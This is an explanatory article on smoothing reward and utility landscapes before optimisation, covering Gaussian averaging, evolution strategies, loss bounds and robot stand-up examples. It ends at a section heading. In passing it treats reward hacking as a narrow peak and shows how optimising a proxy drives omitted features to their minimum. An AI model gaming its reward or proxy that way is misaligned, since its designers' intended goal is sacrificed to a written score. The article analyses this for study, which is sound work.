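# Smoothing a Reward or Utility Landscape Before Optimising It

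## Why an optimiser can get stuck, and what smoothing changes

An optimiser is a procedure that searches a space of choices for the one with the highest score. Many optimisers, including the ones that train neural networks, start with one choice, estimate which small change would raise the score, make that change, and repeat. This works very well on some scoring functions, but on others the search stalls at a mediocre choice or never makes progress. Smoothing methods address those cases by optimising an easier function that resembles the original, in the hope that a good choice for the easier function is also good for the original.

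Smoothing can fail because the smoothed function differs too much from the original. Optimisation can also fail, with or without smoothing, because the original function may poorly describe what its designers wanted.

### A robot learning to stand

In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation to get up from lying on its back, then tested it on concrete, grass and snow. The robot's *policy*, the rule that turns what it senses into what it does, is a neural network. At every step the network takes in 868 numbers (tilt, joint angles, joint speeds, their recent history and an estimate of the surroundings) and outputs 23, one for each joint it controls. The output also depends on the network's *parameters*, a long list of adjustable numbers written $\theta$. Training the policy means changing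 $\theta$.

At each step $t$ the robot receives a *reward* $r_t$, a number that a formula computes from the state of its body. He and colleagues add up six terms: how close the body is to standing height, whether it is rising, how upright it is, whether it stands on both feet, whether the force on the feet is growing, and how symmetric the movements are. The *objective*, the single quantity that the optimiser tries to make as large as possible, is the total reward that a policy can expect over one attempt:

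$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]$$

$T$ is the number of steps in the attempt, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many attempts, since a robot lands in a slightly different position each time it falls. The corresponding term in economics and decision theory is *utility*, a number for how good a whole outcome is. Rewards come step by step, but $J$ sums them into one number, so the mathematics of climbing is the same for reward and utility.

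Now picture every possible $\theta$ as a location on a map, with $J(\theta)$ as the height of the ground there. This picture is the *landscape*. The *gradient*, written $\nabla J(\theta)$, is the list of slopes at one location, one slope per parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient ascent takes a short step that way and then measures again:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla J(\theta)$$

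where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Training algorithms for robots usually have to estimate the gradient from trial attempts. They make an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected. So the gradient carries information only about the immediate neighbourhood, and the estimate needs attempts that differ in reward. If every attempt earns the same, there is nothing to compare.

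A climb of this kind ends at a *local optimum*, a point higher than all its close neighbours but perhaps not the highest overall. *A multi-objective optimization framework for sustainable transitions* (2026) gives a small example from government planning, using a landscape borrowed from biology, where height stands for the fitness of a genotype. Three public policies can each take one of five settings, which makes 125 combinations. One climb gets stuck at settings 2, 4 and 3. Another climb follows the same rule on the same landscape but starts from a different point, at 0, 0 and 1, and reaches 1, 4 and 4, the best combination the budget allows.

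### Small peaks, plains and cliffs

The landscape for standing up is rough. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, mapped 27 standard tasks in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward. They took the parameters of a trained policy, shifted them by varying amounts along two random directions, and ran each shifted policy for at least 200,000 steps to measure its average total reward. One of the tasks was Gymnasium's *Humanoid Standup*, in which a simulated human figure starts on the ground and must stand up, and stay up, by applying torques at its joints. Its surface came out fairly spiky. On ground like that the gradient may be perfectly accurate and still describe only the side of the nearest bump, so a climber that follows it reaches the top of the bump and stops. (These maps are two-dimensional slices through a space with a great many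 dimensions, so some bumps may have a way round that the slice leaves out.)

*PhoneBot* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a local optimum in a real robot, a small walking machine controlled by a smartphone. The robot learned to walk with one foot always in front and most of the load on one leg, although its body is symmetric and did not require a limp. Across five training runs with different random seeds, some learned to lift the swinging foot and others dragged it. The robot was capable of a balanced gait, but training did not find it until the researchers added a left-right mirrored copy of the robot's experience to each update. The average difference between the gait and its mirror image then fell from 0.254 to 0.003 radians.

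Getting up from the floor also involves a dip in reward. He and colleagues point out that the torso has to tilt down for some seconds before it can tilt up. A policy that has learned only the first half of the movement can therefore score lower than one that lies still.

Suppose the designers now drop the six reward terms and reward only success. He et al. count an attempt as successful if the robot's head is at least 1.1 metres up when the attempt ends. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else would be easy to write and hard to dispute, but it makes the landscape flat with one spike. An untrained policy twitches on the floor and scores 0, as do nearly all the policies close to it. The gradient there is zero. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*, and call a reward *dense* if it also responds to partial progress.

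Optimisers that don't use gradients have the same problem. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arises in a planner, a program that samples many candidate sequences of actions, keeps the few with the highest predicted reward, and centres its next round of sampling on their weighted average. If every candidate has a predicted reward of zero, the planner picks those few at random and weights them equally, so their average is just noise.

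Sullivan and colleagues found such plains in video games with sparse rewards. In *Private Eye*, a wide region of zero reward surrounded the trained policy, with a much higher peak far away. The parts of these sparse-reward surfaces that were not flat were often extremely noisy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the standard deviation of the score averaged more than five times its mean, so an optimiser has to distinguish a slight slope from large random variation in the score.

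At a cliff, the gradient is clear but points the wrong way. The reward stays level or rises up to an edge, then collapses, so the slope one step before the edge doesn't reveal the drop. A policy that goes over the edge may land in a flat region of low reward, where the gradient doesn't help it get back.

To check that the cliffs were not just artefacts of plotting, Sullivan and colleagues picked 12 moments in training where the gradient pointed at a cliff and 12 where it did not, then continued training briefly with two common algorithms. At the setting with the sharpest contrast, the algorithm A2C lost 7.0% of its reward at the cliffs and gained 4.4% elsewhere. PPO, a later algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy, never averaged a change of more than 0.4% in either direction at any setting, whether at the cliffs or elsewhere. Its smaller updates prevented large losses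 at the cliffs, but in these brief tests they also kept it from gaining much elsewhere.

### Smoothing the landscape

Shorter steps help at a cliff and repeated restarts help among small peaks, but neither helps much on a wide plain. Smoothing changes the landscape itself. The simplest form gives each location a new height that depends on the heights around it. Small bumps merge into the hill beneath them, a spike spreads into a mound with sloping sides, and the drop beyond a cliff lowers the ground on the near side of the edge, so the gradient there reflects the drop. Blake and Zisserman (1987) developed the idea for computer vision in *Visual Reconstruction*. They wanted to recover surfaces from images, in which brightness, colour and depth vary continuously almost everywhere but jump in a few places. A fitting procedure that allows for jumps faces many local optima. Their algorithm, which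 the abstract describes as efficient and free of randomness, starts with an approximation that has a single optimum and returns to the original problem in stages. They called it *graduated non-convexity*. Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, credit them with the term and the first explicit statement of the idea.

### The smoothing gap and the specification gap

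Smoothing puts a third function alongside two that were there already. The *written objective* $f$ is the reward or utility function as its designers specified it, before any smoothing. The *smoothed objective* $\hat f$ is the easier function that the optimiser climbs in its place. The *intended goal* $u$ is what the designers want, whether or not anyone could write it down. If we pretend for a moment that all three use the same scale, the total error at any choice $x$ splits into two parts:

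$$\hat f(x) - u(x) = \underbrace{\hat f(x) - f(x)}_{\text{smoothing gap}} + \underbrace{f(x) - u(x)}_{\text{specification gap}}$$

Even a large gap is harmless unless it changes which choice scores highest. If $\hat f$ were $f$ plus 10 everywhere, the smoothing gap would be 10 and the best choice would stay the same. *Fidelity* means how closely optimising the smoothed objective also optimises the written one, so it does not measure the specification gap.

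There can be a smoothing gap without a specification gap. Suppose designers want an agent to reach one square near the middle of an empty 10 by 10 grid, and the written objective is 1 on that square and 0 everywhere else, which is exactly what they want. Smoothing then replaces each square's score with the average over itself and its eight neighbours. The goal square drops from 1 to 1/9, and each of the eight squares around it rises from 0 to 1/9. All nine now have the same score, so a climber can stop right beside the goal because no move would raise its score.

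Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example that works the other way round. A *proxy* is a simplified, measurable stand-in for something people care about, such as test scores for education. Suppose that only happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ matter, and that true utility is $x + y$. Neither quantity can go below zero, and because resources are finite, $2^x + 2^y$ cannot exceed 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the written objective is $x$ alone.

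The proxy's landscape is a straight ramp, so it needs no smoothing. An optimiser that starts at $x = 3$, $y = 3$, where true utility is 6, climbs to the proxy's exact maximum at about $x = 4.25$, $y = 0$. True utility there is only about 4.25, whereas the highest achievable value is about 6.64, where $x$ and $y$ are equal. Neth takes the model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved a more general result: if increasing any feature uses up limited resources and the proxy leaves some features out, fully optimising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value.

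Neth does not conclude that proxies always do harm. From a start at $x = 2$, $y = 2$, the same climb raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25. Whether a specification gap hurts depends partly on how good the starting point is and how far the omitted features can fall.

Both gaps appear in work on training robots to stand up. He et al. compared their policy with one trained on rewards designed by other researchers for animated characters. From a face-up position, the other policy passed the 1.1-metre test in 92.6% of attempts, close to the 95.3% for theirs. But its commands were nearly ten times as jittery, and the robot kept jumping after it had stood up. Owners of physical robots want them to stand still and avoid straining their motors, but the reward did not account for this, and smoothing it would not have fixed the omission.

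The stand-up reward in *PhoneBot* includes a precaution against the smoothing gap. It gives some credit for joints in their standing pose, which a robot could earn by folding its legs while still on the floor. Hou and colleagues therefore gave the two pose terms small weights, 0.02 and 0.0125, compared with 7.5 for the largest height term.

Engineers mainly smooth objectives by averaging the score over nearby points, adding noise to the agent's behaviour, giving credit for partial progress, or training a model to produce graded scores from human or AI judgements. Averaging and behavioural noise use only the written objective, while partial credit and learned scores add judgements about what counts as progress or quality, which can introduce new errors.

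## Smoothing by averaging over nearby points

An averaging rule has to fix which neighbours count and by how much. The most common rule weights them by a bell curve. Take a choice $x$ made up of $d$ numbers, add random noise to each number, score the result with the written objective $f$, and average the scores over all possible noise:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x + \sigma\varepsilon)\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

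Here $\varepsilon$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The smoothing width $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Distant points also contribute to the average, but very little.

Hazan and colleagues average over a ball instead:

$$\hat f_\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x + \delta u)\right]$$

where $u$ is a uniformly random point in the ball of radius 1. Every point within a distance $\delta$ of $x$ counts equally, and points further away don't count at all. The nine-square average in the grid example was a crude version of this.

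The two widths are not directly comparable when $d$ is large. Gaussian noise moves every coordinate at once, so its typical length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a network with a million parameters, even $\sigma = 0.02$ means averaging over points at a distance of about 20.

Both formulas average the score of a complete choice. A designer using a physics simulator could instead smooth the collision rule or the motion at each time step. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a report on simulators that can compute slopes, points out that these approaches generally define different optimisation problems.

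### Heat and ripples

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, connect Gaussian averaging to the spread of heat. Suppose the heights of the landscape are temperatures along a metal bar at time 0. Heat then flows from hot places to cold ones according to

$$2\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \Delta u$$

where $u(x,t)$ is the temperature at place $x$ and time $t$, and $\Delta u$ measures how sharply the temperature curves there. A peak curves downwards, so it cools. A dip curves upwards, so it warms. Sharp features change fastest. At time $t = \sigma^2$ the temperature at $x$ is exactly $f_\sigma(x)$, so doubling the smoothing width means letting the heat spread for four times as long.

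The same equation gives the effect on a ripple. Take $f(x) = \cos(kx)$, where $k$ is the frequency and $2\pi/k$ is the distance from one crest to the next. The curvature of this wave is $-k^2$ times the wave itself, so heat flow shrinks it without changing its shape. By time $\sigma^2$ its height has shrunk by a factor of

$$e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$$

(Wang and colleagues print $e^{-k^2 t}$, which is correct for a heat equation without the 2 on the left.) Because the exponent depends on $k^2$, averaging shrinks fine ripples much more than broad hills. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a wave with $k = 1$ keeps 99.5% of its height, one with $k = 10$ keeps 61%, and one with $k = 30$ keeps about 1%.

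For a full example, put a ripple on a broad hill:

$$f(x) = -x^2 + 2\cos(10x)$$

The highest point is at $x = 0$, where $f = 2$, but the function has 32 other peaks. At $x = 3$ the slope is about $+13.8$, so gradient ascent from there moves away from the best point and stops at about $x = 3.11$, where $f$ is about $-7.8$. Averaging gives

$$f_\sigma(x) = -x^2 - \sigma^2 + 2e^{-50\sigma^2}\cos(10x)$$

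The hill has the same curvature everywhere, so every point on it drops by $\sigma^2$. The ripple shrinks by the factor above, with $k = 10$.

| Smoothing width $\sigma$ | Ripple height | Number of peaks | Height at $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 33 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 19 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.304 | 0.02 | 1 | −0.07 |

The last false peaks disappear at a width of about 0.248. From about 0.304 the function is also *concave*, which means that it never curves upwards, so its slope falls steadily from left to right. At that width the slope at $x = 3$ is about $-5.8$, and a climber that starts there reaches $x = 0$. The smoothing gap at the peak is now about $-2.07$, larger than the original height of the peak, yet the best choice has not moved. (A function that is concave from the start stays concave under averaging, as Starnes, Dereventsov and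 Webster (2024), in *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)*, note, so averaging doesn't add false peaks to an easy landscape.)

Smoothing doesn't move the optimum here because the hill and the ripple both peak at 0. If the ripple is $2\sin(10x)$ instead, the written objective peaks at about $x = 0.156$, with a value of 1.98. Heavy smoothing erases the ripple and moves the peak towards $x = 0$, where the written objective is 0.

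Tran, Du and Zhang (2023), in *Convergence analysis for a nonlocal gradient descent method via directional Gaussian smoothing*, prove a general version for a single smooth hill with a wave-like ripple on top. If the smoothing width is about the ripple's wavelength, the climb ends near the top, at a distance at most proportional to that wavelength. No method can guarantee better without further assumptions about the ripple. They treat the hill as the true objective and the ripple as measurement error, so averaging brings the optimiser closer to what the designers want. If the ripple is part of the goal, the same averaging discards information about that goal.

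A flat average over a ball can invert a ripple instead of just shrinking it. In one dimension it multiplies the ripple by $\sin(k\delta)/(k\delta)$, which is negative for some widths, so crests become troughs. With $\delta = 0.4$, the factor for the cosine example is about $-0.19$. The smoothed objective then has a dip at $x = 0$ and its highest points at about $x = \pm 0.30$, in the troughs of the original ripple, where $f$ is about $-2.06$. Gaussian averaging cannot invert a single ripple, because its factor is always positive.

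### Estimating the smoothed slope from scores alone

For a neural network, nobody can compute the average exactly, because it is an integral over as many dimensions as there are parameters. But gradient ascent needs only the slope of the average, which sampling can estimate.

Write $y$ for the perturbed point $x + \sigma\varepsilon$ and $p$ for the bell-curve density of the noise. Then

$$f_\sigma(x) = \int f(y)\, p(y - x)\, dy$$

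The variable $x$ now appears only inside the bell curve. To find how the average changes with $x$, it is enough to differentiate the bell curve, and $f$ itself never needs a derivative. The result is

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right]$$

An optimiser can try random perturbations, multiply each one by its score, and average the results. Perturbations with high scores get more weight, so the average points uphill on the smoothed landscape.

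In practice it helps to try each perturbation together with its mirror image. In the ripple example at $x = 3$, with $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = \pm 1$, the scores are $f(3.3) \approx -10.92$ and $f(2.7) \approx -7.87$. Dividing their difference by $2\sigma = 0.6$ gives a slope of about $-5.1$. Two scores are enough to find the right direction here, since the exact slope of the smoothed objective is about $-5.8$. The slope of the written objective has the opposite sign.

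Pairing also cancels any large constant in the score. Without it, if every policy earns about 1,000 points, the formula multiplies each random perturbation by about 1,000, and these terms average out only over many samples. Subtracting $f(x)$ from every score has a similar effect. Choromanski, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization*, show that neither method is always better. For the same number of evaluations, subtraction has the smaller error on a straight slope, but mirrored pairs are exact at the turning point of a parabola, where every draw gives the correct gradient of zero. They also prove that making the sampled directions perpendicular to one another reduces the error further without adding bias.

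*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, contrasts this with older numerical methods. The standard approach, finite differences, approximates the slope of $f$ itself. It takes $d + 1$ evaluations and always leaves some error. The estimator that Nesterov analysed with Spokoiny takes two evaluations, and on average it gives the exact slope of a slightly different function, $f_\sigma$. Each step needs fewer evaluations, but the number of steps still grows with $d$. No method that uses only such pairs of scores can do better than growth in proportion to $d$.

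Hazan and colleagues give two estimators for the ball average, depending on what the optimiser can measure:

- If it can measure slopes, it picks a random point in the ball and uses the slope there, $\nabla f(x + \delta u)$.
- If it can measure only scores, it picks a random direction $v$ of length 1 and uses $\frac{d}{\delta} f(x + \delta v)\, v$.

Averaging slopes works because, on a landscape without jumps, the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. The value-only estimator looks stranger, since it samples the surface of the ball and ignores the interior. One dimension shows why that is right. As an interval from $x - \delta$ to $x + \delta$ slides to the right, it gains a little at the right end and loses a little at the left, so the slope of its average is

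$$\frac{f(x + \delta) - f(x - \delta)}{2\delta}$$

and the interior cancels out. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, prove the version for any number of dimensions, and they do not need $f$ to have slopes at all. Their motivating case is a company that divides its advertising budget among several channels each week and learns only its total profit, never what another division would have earned.

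Working from scores alone makes the estimates much noisier. If the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$, neither does a sampled slope, but an estimate from one score can be as large as $dC/\delta$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $C$ is the largest possible score. With 1,000 parameters, scores up to 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, that limit is 10,000. Subtracting $f(x)$ from the score first lowers the limit to $dL$, because the score can change by at most $L\delta$ over a distance $\delta$. This is still $d$ times the limit for a sampled slope.

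The slope-averaging estimator has a different weakness. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it with a step function. Let $f$ be 0 to the left of an edge and 1 to the right. Averaging turns the step into a smooth ramp, whose slope at the edge is about 4 when $\sigma = 0.1$. But the original function has zero slope at every sampled point, so the average of the sampled slopes is also zero. The value-only estimator stays correct because it compares scores on both sides of the edge.

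Replacing the step with a very steep ramp does not fix this. Suppose one sample in a thousand lands on the ramp and returns a slope of 1,000, while the rest return 0. The true average slope is 1, but a batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing only zeros. The slope-based estimator will then appear to have no variance, so a program that chooses the estimator with less variance will choose the wrong one. Suh and colleagues therefore combine the two estimators, with a check that limits how much the result can differ from the value-only estimate.

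It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) reports that the earlier check needed separate tuning for each task and used samples inefficiently. On simulated robot-control tasks, a method that weights the estimators by their variance at each time step gave strong results without testing for jumps. The paper concludes that controlling variance often matters more than removing the bias.

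### Evolution strategies

The value-only formula is also the core of *evolution strategies*, a family of algorithms that researchers developed in the 1970s by analogy with natural selection. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple version at OpenAI to train neural-network policies. Each round has three steps:

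1. Draw $n$ random perturbations $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$ of the policy's parameters $\theta$.
2. Run each perturbed policy, with parameters $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i$, for one attempt and record its total reward $F_i$.
3. Move the parameters towards the perturbations that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. The sum is a sampled version of the gradient formula, so the algorithm climbs $f_\sigma$, which Salimans and colleagues describe as a "Gaussian-blurred version" of the original objective. They distinguish this from adding noise to the agent's actions, which smooths the landscape in another way and has its own section below.

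The method is easy to run on many computers in parallel. If every machine has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct their perturbations, so each machine only has to send out its score, a single number. With 1,440 parallel workers, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under 10 minutes. On most Atari games, evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to match its final performance, although each unit of data took about a third of the computation. With about the same total computation, evolution strategies did better than A3C's published results on 23 games and worse on 28.

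In some runs, the humanoid also learned to walk sideways or backwards. The researchers never saw this with TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds noise to actions, and they take it as a sign of a different kind of exploration. It shows that averaging found different peaks, but not that those peaks were better.

Salimans and colleagues also replaced the scores in each round with their ranks, so that one extreme score could not dominate the update. They report that this made the algorithm less likely to get stuck in local optima early in training. But an update based on ranks no longer estimates the slope of $f_\sigma$, so the fidelity results for Gaussian averaging do not directly apply. They saw no benefit from adapting $\sigma$ during training, so they kept it fixed, whereas the staged methods covered in a later section change it.

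Averaging helps in a flat region only if some of the perturbed policies score differently from the rest. In some Atari games, the perturbed networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen. The researchers addressed this with *virtual batch normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the network using a fixed set of example inputs and makes an untrained policy respond more to small changes in the image. This changed which policy each set of parameters produces, and so which policies count as neighbours, though the written objective and $\sigma$ could stay the same.

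The number of steps can grow in proportion to $d$, which could make the method impractical for large networks. However, Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of parameters. For example, giving a simple prediction model every input twice doubles its parameters without making the problem harder. This argument is also relevant to more recent work that applies evolution strategies to language models, which the section on reward hacking discusses.

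### How much averaging can cost

A limit on the slope of the written objective also limits the damage that averaging can do. Suppose that between any two points the height changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Mathematicians call such a function *$L$-Lipschitz*. The ball average at $x$ only uses points within $\delta$ of $x$, and at each of them the height differs from $f(x)$ by at most $\delta L$. An average of such heights can't differ from $f(x)$ by more than that either:

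$$|\hat f_\delta(x) - f(x)| \le \mathbb{E}\left[\,|f(x + \delta u) - f(x)|\,\right] \le \delta L$$

Now let $x^*$ be the best choice under the written objective and $\hat x$ the best choice under the smoothed one. Then

$$f(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat f_\delta(\hat x) - \delta L \;\ge\; \hat f_\delta(x^*) - \delta L \;\ge\; f(x^*) - 2\delta L$$

The outer two inequalities follow from the limit on the smoothing gap, applied once at each point. The middle one holds because $\hat x$ is the highest point of the smoothed objective. So an optimiser that finds the top of the smoothed landscape loses at most $2\delta L$ on the written objective. If it stops below the top, the shortfall adds to this maximum loss.

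*How to Look Inside the Black Box* shows that the gap for Gaussian averaging is at most $\sigma L\sqrt{d}$, because the noise typically has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The same argument limits the loss to $2\sigma L\sqrt{d}$. If the slope changes at a rate of at most $B$, the limit on the gap becomes $B\sigma^2 d/2$, which is much smaller when $\sigma$ is small.

Some functions have no single $L$. For example, $-x^2$ keeps getting steeper as $x$ moves away from 0. *Subdifferentially polynomially bounded functions and Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order optimization* (2024) covers functions whose slope grows no faster than some power of the distance from the origin, and proves an upper bound on the gap. This bound grows with that distance, so it can be far larger than the actual gap, which for $-x^2$ is $\sigma^2$ in size everywhere.

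These results concern the height of the chosen point, not its location. If two distant peaks are almost equally high, slight smoothing can move the optimum from one to the other with almost no loss in score. Choromanski and colleagues warn that the best parameters for the smoothed and written objectives are not, in general, guaranteed to be close. They do note that the smoothed objective's maximum is never above the written one's, because an average can't exceed the largest of the values averaged.

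For a spike, the limit of $2\delta L$ is correct but useless. Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal, falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance of 0.01, and is 0 everywhere else, so the slope $L$ is 100. To guide a climber 0.5 away from the goal, the average has to reach almost that far. With $\delta = 0.5$, the limit on the reward lost by smoothing is 100, but no choice could lose more than 1. The limit is informative only when $\delta$ is below 0.005, and smoothing that narrow extends the region of nonzero reward from 0.01 to less than 0.015 from the goal. With a sparse reward, therefore, a width small enough to give a useful limit is too small to help a distant climber.

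At a cliff, the height changes over zero distance, so no finite $L$ exists. For example, a reward might rise in a straight line from 0 at $x = -1$ to 1 at $x = 0$ and then drop to 0. At the edge, half of the averaged points lie beyond the drop, so the smoothed height is only about one half. Narrower averaging doesn't close the gap between the true and smoothed heights there, which is 0.525 with $\delta = 0.1$ and about 0.503 with $\delta = 0.01$.

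Even so, the loss in this example is small. The smoothed objective peaks at $x = -\delta$, just far enough back that the average no longer includes the drop, and the written reward there is only $\delta$ below its maximum. Suh and colleagues describe a similar effect in a simulation where a ball strikes a pivoting bar and the goal is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Following the gradient of the original objective eventually makes the ball miss the bar, whereas the smoothed objective has a local optimum in the safe region. But moving back from a drop only works if there is high ground to move back to. On a narrow ledge with a drop on each side, a wide average includes low ground at every point, so the smoothed value of the whole ledge can fall below that of a lower but broader hill elsewhere.

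## What averaging favours: wide hills, lost peaks and hidden pits

For bell-shaped peaks there is an exact rule for when a lower, broader hill overtakes a higher, narrower one. Take a peak of height $h$ and width $s$ centred at $c$, in $d$ dimensions:

$$f(x) = h\,e^{-\|x-c\|^2/(2s^2)}$$

At a distance $s$ from the centre, the ground has fallen to about 61% of $h$. Gaussian averaging turns this bump into another bump with the same centre. Its width grows to $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, because the squared widths of the bump and the noise add. Averaging only moves height from place to place, so the volume under the bump stays the same, and that volume is proportional to the height times the width to the power $d$. The height therefore has to fall to

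$$h\left(\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

When $\sigma$ is much larger than $s$, this is roughly $h s^d/\sigma^d$. Heavy averaging therefore ranks peaks by volume, and height matters only as one factor in that volume.

### A tall narrow peak against a low wide one

Suppose a landscape has a peak of height 10 and width 0.1 at $x = 0$, and a hill of height 6 and width 1 at $x = 4$. The two barely overlap, so the rule gives the smoothed height of each separately. The last two columns of the table show the same peaks in ten dimensions.

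| $\sigma$ | Narrow peak, $d=1$ | Wide hill, $d=1$ | Narrow peak, $d=10$ | Wide hill, $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 8.94 | 5.99 | 3.28 | 5.93 |
| 0.1 | 7.07 | 5.97 | 0.31 | 5.71 |
| 0.2 | 4.47 | 5.88 | 0.003 | 4.93 |

In one dimension the two heights are equal at a $\sigma$ of about 0.135. Just below that width, the smoothed objective still peaks at $x = 0$. Just above it, the best choice jumps to $x = 4$, and the optimiser loses 4 points on the written objective. (The $2\sigma L$ limit from the previous section allows a loss of about 16 here.)

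The switch comes at a much smaller $\sigma$ in higher dimensions, about 0.033 in ten dimensions and 0.0032 in a thousand, because the typical length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ in ten dimensions, a typical perturbation moves the point by 0.32, three times the width of the narrow peak, so almost every sample misses the peak.

This calculation assumes that the peak is narrow in every direction. Suppose it has a width of 0.1 in one direction and a width of 1 in the other nine. Its smoothed height at $\sigma = 0.1$ is then about 6.8, still above the wide hill's 5.7. So a large network doesn't automatically lose its best solutions to a small amount of averaging. The effect depends on how many directions a solution is sensitive to, and how sensitive it is to each.

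Losing the narrow peak is harmful if the written objective scores it correctly, but it helps if the peak is a reward hack. The section on reward hacking discusses whether hacks tend to be narrow peaks.

### What evolution strategies find

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether evolution strategies prefer broad regions. They compared the version that Salimans and colleagues used with ordinary gradient ascent, first on two-dimensional landscapes where every step is visible.

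The *Fleeting Peaks* landscape rises to the right but has a row of small local optima along the way. With $\sigma = 0.16$, the evolution strategy passed over all of them and reached the highest region. With 0.048 it moved from one small peak to the next and got stuck on the last, and with 0.002 it stopped at the first, as gradient ascent did. Gradient ascent did better on *Narrowing Path*, where the ground also rises to the right but the high strip gets thinner. It followed the strip to its end, while the evolution strategy with $\sigma = 0.12$ stopped early because further along too many of its perturbed copies fell off the sides.

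Averaging also helped the evolution strategy cross a gap of zero reward to reach higher ground, because with $\sigma = 0.18$ some samples landed on the far side. Gradient ascent could also cross if it had enough momentum, a common technique that keeps a search moving in its recent direction. But when Lehman and colleagues removed the higher ground, momentum carried gradient ascent into the empty region, whereas the evolution strategy stayed where it was because its samples found no higher reward beyond the gap.

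Lehman and colleagues then used evolution strategies, TRPO and a genetic algorithm to train networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. The genetic algorithm copies its best-scoring networks and makes small random changes to the copies. All three methods reached an average of about 6,000 points. The researchers took ten independently trained networks from each method, made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each with $\sigma = 0.02$, and scored every copy over 100 attempts. For each network, they divided the median score of the copies by the score of the original. The networks trained with evolution strategies kept significantly more of their performance than those trained with either other method ($p < 0.01$).

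The test used noise of the same size as the evolution strategy's training noise, so it is good evidence that the method found a broad solution in parameter space, but weaker evidence that the solution can withstand other disturbances, such as a push or a slippery floor. Lehman and colleagues suggest that robustness to parameter noise might also bring robustness to such disturbances, but they leave the question open. Broad solutions can also arise without averaging. TRPO's networks were significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO never perturbs parameters at random.

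### A pit under the summit

An average can be high even if the point at its centre is terrible. For example, suppose a two-dimensional landscape has a hill of height 20 and width 1, with a pit of depth 100 and width 0.1 at its summit. A safe hill of height 12 and width 1 stands far away. The written objective at the centre of the pit is $20 - 100 = -80$.

Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the shrinkage rule applies to the hill and the pit separately. With $\sigma = 1$, the pitted hill falls from 20 to 10 and the safe hill from 12 to 6. The pit shrinks much more:

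$$100 \times \frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.99$$

The smoothed score at the pit's centre is therefore about 9.0, the highest on the landscape. An optimiser that maximises the smoothed objective will choose the spot where the written objective is lowest.

The written objective is also highest on the pitted hill, but on a ring about 0.35 from the centre, where the score is about 18.6. Light averaging moves the best choice outwards, because too many samples around a closer point would fall into the pit. At $\sigma = 0.3$ the ring is about 0.63 from the centre. With wider averaging the ring shrinks again, and from a $\sigma$ of about 0.52 the smoothed objective peaks exactly over the pit.

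Lehman and colleagues observed this sequence on a landscape they called *Donut*, a hill with a small hole at its summit where the reward is zero. With $\sigma = 0.002$, the evolution strategy settled at the edge of the hole. With 0.04, it stayed far enough away that even the tail of its samples missed the hole. With 0.16, it settled in the middle of the hole, because its perturbed copies had the highest average reward there.

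A pit of a given width lowers the smoothed score less in higher dimensions, because it takes up a smaller share of the hill. In one dimension with $\sigma = 1$, a pit a tenth as wide as the hill lowers the smoothed score at the centre by about 9.9, to about 4.2. The best point on the pitted hill then scores about 5.0, so the safe hill wins with 8.5. In two dimensions, the pit takes up only about a hundredth of the hill's area, and the pitted hill wins. In ten dimensions, the same pit would lower the smoothed score by about a hundred-millionth of a point.

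### When the agent really does miss its target

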